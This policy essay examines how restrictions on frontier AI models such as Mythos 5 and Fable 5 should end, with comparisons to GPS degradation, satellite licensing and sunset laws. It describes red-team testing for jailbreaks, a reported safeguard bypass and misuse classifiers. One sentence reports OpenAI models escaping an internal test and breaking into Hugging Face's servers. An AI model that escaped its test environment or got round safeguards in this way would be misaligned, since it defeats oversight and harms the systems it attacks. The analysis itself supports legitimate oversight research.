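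*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, a later paper by Anthropic staff (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), describes a method in which the model assesses each conversation right after answering. On Fable 5 it flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. An exit condition should likewise specify both a detection rate and a false-positive rate, though a test that uses another classifier as its standard can't count misuse that both the method and the classifier miss. The paper also reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is a good reason to keep measuring after release.

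When harmful requests are rare, even a 1 per cent false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 78 per cent of them would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be tolerable if a flag only queues a conversation for review, but much less so if it blocks the answer.

### A trigger that somebody can check

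The table sets out a trigger for ending a general restriction on a model's cybersecurity abilities. The numbers are only examples.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which failure rate? | With 500 hours of expert work, testers complete no more than 2 of 100 tasks, and find no universal jailbreak that the developer hasn't since fixed and had retested |
| Against which tasks? | Harmful tasks chosen before testing starts, which the model can do without safeguards and no unvetted outside model can |
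| Measured by whom? | A public testing body that can publish its results, with API access and the ability to rewind conversations |
| Over what period? | Up to 30 days on the exact version the public will get, then again every three months and after any major change |
| What ceiling on false alarms? | 1 per cent of harmless requests overall, and 10 per cent of harmless requests from people who work in security |

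The number of tasks matters because small tests are easy to pass by luck. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would get through 20 tasks without a failure about 36 per cent of the time. The choice of tasks also matters. Anthropic used ones that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure to complete a task would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. This was a sound way to test blocking, but it gives less evidence about the harder attacks that led the company to restrict Mythos.

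The ceiling on false alarms works better as a deadline after release than as a condition for opening the model. Otherwise, everyone who wanted Fable 5 for writing or accounting would have had to wait until its biology classifier improved. The developer may open the model with crude safeguards but has, say, 60 days to get below the ceiling or publish its reasons for missing it. Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in 59 days without any such rule. Because a developer could reduce false alarms by letting more attacks through, it must also report the safeguards' failure rate again at the same time.

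Fable 5 would not have met this trigger on 9 June, because AISI had had only a few days to test the final safeguards. Five full-time testers would need two and a half weeks to complete 500 hours of testing. Most customers would have lost little by waiting that long, and a published result from AISI might have made the later dispute over Amazon's report easier to settle. A delay of many months would be harder to justify, since testers can keep working after release and a developer can tighten a hosted model's safeguards at any time.

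### From users to requests

A critic could say that none of this ends a restriction. Before June, Anthropic refused most people access, and now it refuses most people's requests for certain kinds of work. A penetration tester without approval couldn't use Mythos to write an exploit in May and couldn't use Fable 5 to write one in July either.

The critic is right about that tester, but the change is large for most other people. A programmer in a country with no Glasswing member, for example, can now use the model for nearly everything else it can do. Blocking a request also does less damage than blocking a person, because the user can still ask for something else.

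The new restriction has drawbacks that the old one lacked. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. For example, because of the June classifier, coding requests that had worked at launch could fail a few weeks later. Every customer's traffic also stays on file for 30 days, even if the customer never asks about security.

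How the request restriction ends depends on the category. Anthropic counts finding a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it. As those models improve, more flaws should move into the low-risk category without anyone having to debate the restriction again. When the company opened flaw-finding to everyone in September, it caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, even though it used a wider safety margin than before.

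Exploit writing has no such rule. In July Anthropic expected to block it "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". The expanded verification programme in October was such a control, and it again restricted who could use the capability. Safeguards can therefore replace a restriction on a whole model, but some of the uses they block will have to be limited to vetted users. That narrower restriction needs its own reason and its own condition for ending.

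## Setting an expiry date and a default

A restriction tied to a test stays in place if nobody runs the test, or if the developer disputes the result. An exit condition should therefore include a date as well as a test, since the date arrives whether or not anyone has run the test. The date's effect depends on the default, which determines whether the restriction lapses or continues if nobody acts by the deadline.

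### Four designs

| Design | If nobody acts | Who must act to get the other result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | It ends | Anyone who wants it longer must impose a new restriction | The 60-day moratorium on some influenza research in 2012, which lasted about a year |
| Ends unless renewed | It ends | Whoever wants to keep it | Temporary conditions on American imaging satellites |
| Review without consequence | It continues | Whoever wants to end it | OpenAI's promise in 2019 to discuss GPT-2 again in six months |
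| No date | It continues | Whoever wants to end it, with no set occasion to ask | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |

When a restriction has a fixed end date, the people who imposed it can usually impose another, so in practice it works like the second design with a more awkward renewal. The effect of an expiry date also depends on whether it applies to the restriction or to a permission granted under it. Under the American encryption rule of 1996, for instance, the permission to export expired after two years.

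The default matters less than the effort of overriding it. An official or company executive deciding whether to end a restriction might weigh the blame they expect if they end it and something goes wrong (b), the credit they expect for the benefits of ending it (v), and the trouble of acting at all (k). If the restriction lapses by default, they will renew it when b − v is greater than k. If it continues by default, they will end it only when v − b is greater than k. So the default decides the outcome only when b and v differ by less than k.

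Suppose b is 5 and v is 2. If renewal takes one email (k = 1), the official sends it, and the restriction survives under either default. If renewal takes a month of work and a public defence (k = 4), the restriction lapses under the first default but survives under the second. A developer that can renew its own restriction with a blog post is close to the one-email case, so an expiry date alone would change little.

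If renewal is harder, a busy official may let a useful restriction lapse. The best renewal requirements are therefore easy to meet when the restriction is justified. For example, a developer required to publish its test results can do so easily if they support the restriction, but will find it awkward if they don't.

### Degraded GPS signals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its position. On 25 March 1990 the Defense Department began deliberately making the civilian signal worse by varying the timing of the satellites' clocks, a feature it called Selective Availability. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reported that civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres with the feature on, and to around 30 metres or better without it. Military receivers could remove the error.

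The department wanted to stop enemies from using GPS to aim weapons. Yet it switched the degradation off from September 1990 to July 1991 to support Operation Desert Storm, according to the official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Desert Storm was the first large war the American military fought after introducing the feature.

Civilians meanwhile found a way to correct the error. Engineers put a receiver at a precisely surveyed point, compared the satellite signals with what they should have been there, and broadcast the difference. Other receivers in the area used this correction to reduce their error to between 1 and 7 metres, which was more accurate than the undegraded signal alone. The US government was itself paying to remove the error it had introduced, because the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building such networks.

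The Defense Department replied that enemies were more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that its forces could jam or destroy local correcting stations. The National Research Council committee countered that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could set up a correcting station, and that Russia's system, GLONASS, broadcast an undegraded signal anyway. It recommended turning the degradation off at once, keeping the power to restore it for three years, and then removing that power.

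The committee instead wanted regional denial. In a war zone, American forces would jam the civilian signal's frequency and navigate by an encrypted signal on another. Jamming would also block the corrected signals, and civilians elsewhere would notice nothing. But military receivers had trouble finding the encrypted signal without first picking up the civilian one. The committee thought industry already had the technology to fix this and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

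Congress then set an unusual default. A law of February 1996, printed in the notes to the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, banned the degradation after 1 May of that year unless the Defense Department submitted a plan for regional denial and for receivers that resisted jamming, with a date for each. The degradation continued after 1 May, so the department presumably submitted one. Requiring a dated plan for replacing a restriction is a good condition for keeping it, because writing the plan brings the end closer.

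In its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (March 1996), the White House said it intended to end the degradation within a decade. From 2000, the President would have to decide every year whether to continue it, based on a written recommendation from the Secretary of Defense.

The first such recommendation was enough to end the degradation. Memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) show that Secretary William Cohen found it to be of "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the economic and international benefits of a better signal. The President's advisers also hoped that ending it would discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo, but Europe still built it. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), the President said the military had demonstrated that it could deny the signals regionally. The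 degradation stopped on 2 May 2000, in the fifth of the ten years that the directive allowed.

It is hard to say how much credit the timetable deserves. The correcting stations had made the restriction largely pointless by 1995, yet it lasted five more years, so good evidence of outside availability was clearly not enough to end it. Regional denial removed the main argument for keeping it. The yearly decision then required the President to consider the question when the answer was fairly easy. Without that requirement, the degradation might well have run until 2006, because nobody had to act sooner.

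The government also made the decision easier by keeping it reversible. Clinton ordered the department to do nothing that would prevent it from switching the feature back on. The government did not decide to buy new satellites without the feature until September 2007, a step that the official page *Selective Availability* describes as making the 2000 decision permanent. Lifting restrictions on a hosted model is similarly reversible, because the developer can restrict access again.

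### Private imaging satellites

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses private American satellites that take pictures of the Earth. Under its rules from 2006, a restriction on some technology stayed in place until the government made a new rule, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020). NOAA reversed this in 2020. The eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sets out the current rules, which sort satellites by what customers can already get elsewhere:

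- Tier 1 satellites produce data that customers can already get from sources outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies.
- Tier 2 satellites produce data that customers can get only from other American licensees.
- Tier 3 satellites produce data that nobody else offers.

The test is whether one product is a market substitute for the other, and whether people other than governments can obtain it "readily and consistently". A satellite moves to a less restricted tier when NOAA finds that a competing product meets this test. It can't move back unless the company asks to change its licence.

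Only Tier 3 satellites can get temporary conditions, such as a limit on how sharp the images may be. Renewing these conditions gets harder with time:

| Period | What the Defense or State Department must do to keep a condition |
|---|---|
| First year | Tell the Commerce Department which conditions it needs and for how long |
| Second and third years | Ask for each one-year extension and show that the risk is specific and compelling, and that nothing less restrictive would deal with it |
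| After three years | The Secretary of Defense or State must make the request personally and cannot delegate it |

The first year starts when the government gets data good enough to judge what the satellite can do, so a late launch doesn't shorten the government's time to prepare. Commerce must warn the two departments 90 days before a condition expires, and the condition ends unless they ask for an extension within 30 days of the warning.

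The first set of conditions expired on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that companies could now take and sell some kinds of images of all but 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. NOAA also dropped every temporary condition on one common type of radar imaging. According to SpaceNews, the radar company Umbra could sell images with a resolution of 16 centimetres, after its old licence had limited it to 25.

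The timing supports the view that the effort needed to extend the conditions matters more than their expiry date. The rules took effect on 20 July 2020, and this first set of conditions expired almost exactly when the three years ran out, so officials had apparently made full use of the easy extensions. Most of the conditions seem to have lapsed once an extension required a cabinet secretary's personal request. NOAA kept a "small number" at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again each year. It didn't publish how many it kept or for whom, so outsiders can't calculate the exact share.

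The 2023 expiry also lifted conditions on satellites that were still ahead of everybody else's, which a trigger based on competitors could not have done. Joe Morrison, a vice president at Umbra, said that NOAA had long made American companies wait until a foreign rival sold the same thing, and that this had now changed. The government had three years to prepare for sharper images by hiding or moving what it didn't want seen. After that, the burden was on the government rather than the companies. The three-year period is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, with a limit on its length.

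However, the rules put a time limit only on licence conditions, and officials can also informally ask a company to withhold images. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration had pressed satellite companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, particularly in the Middle East. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported that American officials feared Iran was using such images to target American bases. That may be an excellent reason, but an informal request has no time limit. If a government asks an AI developer to keep a model restricted, the request should have the same expiry date as the developer's own decision.

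### How long a term should last

A restriction that can end only on a renewal date will usually outlast the reason for it. If that reason is equally likely to disappear at any point in the term, the restriction will continue for an average of half a term after it disappears, which is six months for a one-year term and about six weeks for a three-month term.

A one-year term was reasonable for satellites, which take years to design and launch. It is too long for AI cyber capabilities, since open-weight models have recently been matching closed ones after roughly four to seven months. Three months would fit better, but a developer with ten restricted capabilities would then face 40 renewals a year, and people who renew restrictions that often tend to stop thinking about each one. The developer can reduce the number of renewals by grouping related capabilities, or by giving longer terms to the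 few that are restricted for reasons unlikely to change soon, such as help with attacking power grids.

### Secret patents

American law also gives patent secrecy orders a one-year term, and most of them never end. If a government agency judges that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold both the application and the patent. The agency can renew the order for another year as often as it likes. On paper, this is the same design as the satellite rules.

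The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, publishes the Patent Office's yearly figures. These come from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave a more recent total of 6,543. In each year of the table, the total equals the previous total plus the new orders minus the rescinded ones, so no orders lapsed without being rescinded. Over the five years, agencies rescinded about 0.27 per cent of the orders in force per year. At that rate, it would take more than 250 years for half of today's orders to end. The rate was higher in fiscal 2018, when FAS counted 77 rescissions, but still only 1.3 per cent.

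A low rescission rate doesn't prove that the orders are out of date, because some of these inventions, particularly those related to nuclear weapons, may be as dangerous as ever. But outsiders can't check because the criteria aren't public, and it would be surprising if hardly any of the thousands of old inventions had become harmless or well known.

Orders are easier to renew under this design than under the satellite rules. An agency can renew an order any number of times, without a cabinet secretary's signature, if it decides that the national interest still requires the order. The affected inventors can't easily campaign against an order that forbids them to describe what they invented, and many have little reason to, since they work for the government or its contractors. According to FAS (2017), only 39 of the 132 new orders in fiscal 2017 fell on private inventors whose work the government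 had no stake in.

### The export law that expired

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the American government control exports of computers, machine tools and other civilian goods with military uses. It would expire unless Congress extended it. By 2001, attempts to reform the Act had failed in Congress more than ten times, according to the US Department of State's *Bush Executive Order Extending Technology Export Controls* (2001). The controls stayed in force after the Act expired that August.

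The controls stayed in force after the Act expired because the President could act more easily than Congress. On 17 August 2001, three days before the expiry, President George W. Bush used a separate law on economic emergencies to continue them. *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (Bush, 2001) declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology, in light of the Act's expiry, was an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The end of the restriction was therefore part of the emergency used to justify continuing it.

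An emergency of this kind also lapses after a year unless the President renews it with a short notice. Presidents renewed this one every August. Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. That year's renewal notice bears the same date and still gives Congress's failure to renew the old Act as the reason, according to Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018). In August 2020 the government published another notice continuing the emergency, although the new law had by then replaced nearly all of the old one.

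Bush's order was defensible. Congress had failed to agree on a new law, but it had not decided that anyone should be able to buy sensitive technology, and suddenly ending all controls could have done real damage. The mistake was to put an expiry date on a whole system that hardly anyone wanted to abolish, and to leave renewal to the body that found it hardest to act. An expiry date is better suited to particular restrictions within such a system.

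The case also shows how easily a developer can replace an expired restriction with another that has the same effect. If a restriction on exploit writing expires and the developer tightens a classifier the next day so that the same requests still fail, the developer has kept its word but users have gained nothing. An exit condition should therefore define the restriction by what people can't do, so that it covers any other measure with the same effect.

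### Research on sunset clauses

Most of the research on laws with expiry dates consists of arguments supported by history, and its conclusions conflict. In a 2007 article on temporary legislation, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen mildly favoured such laws as a response to newly recognised risks. Legislators often have to act on a new danger before they know much about it, and an expiry date makes them reconsider the law once they have learned more. It also leaves the work of passing a law to those who want the policy to continue.

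Rebecca Kysar, another legal scholar, studied temporary provisions in American tax law and was much more critical. Congress repeatedly renewed many of them. Each approaching deadline gave the companies that benefited a reason to lobby and donate, and gave legislators a reason to keep setting deadlines. A short term also made a tax break look cheaper in budget forecasts than it turned out to be.

Gersen and Kysar disagree less than they seem to. Gersen's argument depends on legislators learning something between deadlines, while in most of Kysar's cases they had little left to learn and much to gain from renewing. A restriction on a new AI capability is at first closer to the situation Gersen describes, because test results and rival models arrive every few months. It may become more like Kysar's cases as vendors build businesses on restricted access.

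American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. Starting with Colorado in 1976, dozens passed laws under which government agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990 and found that legislatures had closed some agencies, mostly minor ones, and changed many others. Some states had suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. These counts are weak evidence of what an expiry date does, since a legislature might have closed a minor board anyway. But like the other cases, they suggest that a review takes a lot of work and seldom ends anything that has determined defenders.

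### Why restrictions outlast their reasons

Ossification has at least three causes, and an outsider can look for signs of each.

Officials get blamed for harm that follows a release, but hardly ever for benefits that a restriction prevented. An executive who opens access to a capability a week before a major attack will have to explain the decision to journalists and perhaps to Congress. One who keeps it closed for an unnecessary year will probably never hear about it, because nobody can identify the flaw that some excluded defender would have found. In the terms used above, b is large and v is close to zero. A renewal document shows this bias when it describes the dangers of release at length but gives no figure for the harm done by waiting, such as the number of applicants turned away or harmless requests blocked. The GPS memo to the President clearly avoids this bias. It set out who would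 gain from a better signal, from airlines to emergency crews, and the Departments of Transportation and Commerce had taken part in the recommendation.

People who have access, such as the security vendors in Project Glasswing, may also gain from others not having it, and so may the developer. One sign of this is that partners advertise their access, and a stronger one is that they argue against letting others in. Their arguments may still be right, since partners know the model better than most people do, so they should be heard if they bring evidence. The satellite case went well partly because the restricted companies were the ones losing sales, and they complained so loudly about the first draft of the 2020 rules that the final version suited them much better. Those shut out of an AI model are mostly small firms and individuals, who are harder to organise.

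Finally, renewal becomes routine. At the first renewal, people argue about whether the restriction is still needed, but by the tenth they only change the date on the previous year's document. For example, Bush's 2002 notice, *Continuation of Emergency Regarding Export Control Regulations*, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2016) use nearly the same words, though they were issued fourteen years apart under different presidents. Repeated wording doesn't prove that renewal has become routine, because the facts may not have changed. A better test is whether the renewal contains any fact from the past year. For an AI restriction, that could be a recent test of the best open model, and a developer that can't supply such a fact hasn't checked whether the restriction is still needed.

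A cap on easy renewals guards against all three causes, but least well against the first, because a cabinet secretary or chief executive fears blame as much as anyone. But they also have many other things to do, so before signing they will want to know why this restriction deserves their time.

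## Who decides, on what evidence, and who can object

Somebody has to judge whether events have met an exit condition, however carefully the developer words it. Until June 2026, the developer nearly always made that judgment. Then, in less than three weeks, the American government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, let about 100 organisations have one of them back, withdrew its order, and got OpenAI to hold back a new model. The government did not publish its criteria for any of these decisions.

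### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows best | What it stands to gain or lose | Its typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, its safeguards and how customers use it | Sales, reputation, its position against rivals | Thinking too well of its own safeguards, or keeping a restriction that suits it |
| A government agency | Attackers, partly from classified intelligence | Blame for an attack; sometimes its own use of the model or a quarrel with the company | Restricting too much on thin evidence |
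| An independent assessor | What the model did in tests | Future access and work, which often depend on developers | Treating what it had time to test as the whole question |
| A court | Whatever the two sides submit | Very little | Ruling too late, or deferring to the government on security |

Developers have a strong financial reason to want their safeguards judged good enough. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks before the June order, with a valuation above $900 billion. A developer may be right that its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders need evidence beyond its own assurance.

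Independent assessors usually need the developer's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. By 26 August, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own reconstruction of the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, according to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for government records on AI. OpenAI had invited both groups, but a developer that doesn't want to know what assessors would find can choose not to invite any.

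Courts can move fast. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked parts of the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", in a separate dispute about military uses of its models. The government appealed, and the two sides were still in court in June, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports. However, courts can't run their own technical tests, and they can act only after somebody sues.

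The work should be divided so that none of the four does all of it. An assessor can establish what the model does, a developer or agency can decide what to do about access, and someone not involved in that decision can hear objections. In June, a single government department did nearly all of this.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that this covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on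 top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It could not check every customer's nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order was about foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off Americans, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, which had been using Mythos 5.

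Anthropic disputed the evidence the same evening. It understood that the order was about the bypass Amazon had reported, but said it had received only "verbal evidence" of it. It considered the bypass minor and said that if the government recalled models for bypasses this narrow, no developer could release anything.

Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised the alarm about the bypass and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. This complaint is partly about Anthropic's conduct, and it could be fair even if the bypass was trivial, since a company that dismisses minor reports might also dismiss serious ones.

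Anthropic has the stronger technical argument on the published evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The government has never published its own evidence, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic responded to Amazon in the days before the order.

Few officials seem to have checked the decision beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global (2026)). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed the Trump administration's earlier dismissal of the risks, which he said had left it without the experts it needed.

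The legal basis for the June order was also uncertain. Just Security thought the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Protect Democracy says the department had never before used the authority behind the order to control access to an AI model.

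An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the 2018 Act gave Lutnick the power to restrict hosted models. His letter restricted the models, but someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. Controlling answers that the models had not yet written would have been difficult to justify, because his own department had said that potential access doesn't count as a release. No court ruled on these questions before the order ended. A lawsuit would have been hard in any case, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

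### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, about 100 of them, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed off the market. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. (In export control, diversion means that a product ends up with people who were not supposed to have it.)

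He also reserved the power to change the scope of the licence requirement "should circumstances change" and to change the list of organisations at any time. Any organisation on the list could therefore lose access the next day without having done anything wrong. The government released neither the names on the list nor the criteria for inclusion, so organisations that were not on it had no published test to meet.

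On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he again cited an evaluation of diversion risks. Anthropic had made several commitments, including to detect and deal with security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to counter the bypass that Amazon found.

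It is hard to tell which of these mattered. Officials had told Anthropic privately that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, which is a sunset condition of a sort. But they never published what would satisfy them, and on 27 June Wingrove and Metz still found it unclear what Anthropic had been required to do. The next developer to receive such a letter can learn from this that it should negotiate, but it still won't know what to fix.

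Eighteen days is very short compared with the years that satellite companies and GPS users waited, but the speed may be due more to Anthropic's access and senior staff than to the process. Tom Brown, one of its founders, met Lutnick in person during the talks, and several other senior people at the company worked on the problem. A small developer would have had a much harder time getting that meeting.

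### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

On the day Anthropic got Mythos 5 partly back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models, and gave them only to selected partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his own announcement with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government they were participating, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. A developer keeps control over the choice of partners only if it can proceed without the government's approval.

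OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

OpenAI's agreement to the request affected customers in much the same way as a short export order, but it was harder to challenge. A company can at least ask a court to review an order, because an order has a date, an author and some claim to legal authority. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was nothing to appeal. It had also just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening, which must have made it easier to agree.

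### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order about this kind of model. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

The order calls for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further, and it concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only for its biology skills would not be covered.

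The other was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, they can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

Trump's order sets no end date for access limited to trusted partners, and no date by which anyone must review that arrangement. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's own head start. The phrase "early access" implies that other people get the model later, but a developer could do everything in the order and never release the model to the public.

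Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory system of licensing or advance approval. That promise is weaker than it looks because a separate clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence but did not breach the order, because he relied on export law. Another clause bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

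The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, also notes that because the framework is voluntary, it could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, asks whether 30 days is what a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and the government has not published one since.

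### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished. It is not classified, but the official said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, representatives of more than a dozen companies went to the White House to look at it, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*

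The press has reported a few details of the framework. Companies can submit closed models for the government to review under agreed security terms, and a clause states that the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

Several groups have tried to get the rest of the White House AI framework. Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wondered whether "maybe mostly blank pages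 *are* the policy". In October two Democratic senators asked what influence the industry had on the text (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the White House cyber office had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The testing framework still appears to be unpublished.

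The government can publish its testing procedure while keeping the questions secret. If the questions were public, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn what the NSA worries about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public measure of computing power or capability, updated as models improve, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

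Secret criteria make restrictions particularly hard to end, because somebody who thinks that a model no longer needs restricting has to show that it no longer meets the criteria, and can't do that without knowing them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose early access to American models, and any exit condition that relies on AISI's tests would need a different tester.

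### The case for a government veto

The administration has said little in public to justify the June order, but there is a good case for it. The government has intelligence about foreign attackers that no company can see. Fable 5 had been out for three days, hundreds of millions of people could use it, and AISI's testers were still making progress against its safeguards when it launched. If the details of a bypass were published before anyone had fixed it, attackers could learn how to use it. A hosted model can also be restored within a day if the concern turns out to be unfounded, so a mistaken suspension does far less harm than a mistaken release might.

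All of this supports acting first and explaining later, but not withholding the explanation forever. By 30 June Anthropic had described the bypass in public and blocked it, so the government no longer had that secret to protect. It may have had another concern that it still can't reveal, but it could say so without giving details.

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position suits a company that had just lost two products to a process without those qualities, but it also concedes a lot, since such a law could permanently block Anthropic's next model.

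Anthropic only partly meets the same standard when it refuses access. Its Cyber Verification Program has published requirements, which the Commerce Department didn't offer, but a rejected firm can appeal to no one outside Anthropic.

### Licensing in all but name

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued on 26 June that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. The main problem, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), was that nobody knew how to get a licence. He thought even the administration didn't know what safety measures would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

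The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to one president holding such a power alone and in secret. Without public rules, he writes, the White House could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

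That example is hypothetical, and there is no sign that anything like it has happened. But a rule that lets outsiders notice if it does happen would burden the government very little.

A law firm's reading of the executive order is more cautious. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalty for companies that stay out of the framework, though those companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted-partner status. They were describing the order as written, and ten days later Lutnick showed that the government had other ways to press companies to take part.

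"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, when Anthropic needed permission to bring its models back and OpenAI waited for permission to release one. It is harder to say whether the term still fits, because outsiders can't see how the government has applied the framework since August. An actual licensing system would be better in some respects, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements, expect an answer by a certain date, and get any refusal in writing.

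Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a congressional right to overrule the decision. This is the most useful of the proposals for anyone writing a sunset condition, because the power would be temporary. The congressional override is its weak point, because Congress rarely passes anything in a few weeks. A restriction that lapses unless Congress approves it would be a stronger check than one that Congress has to vote down.

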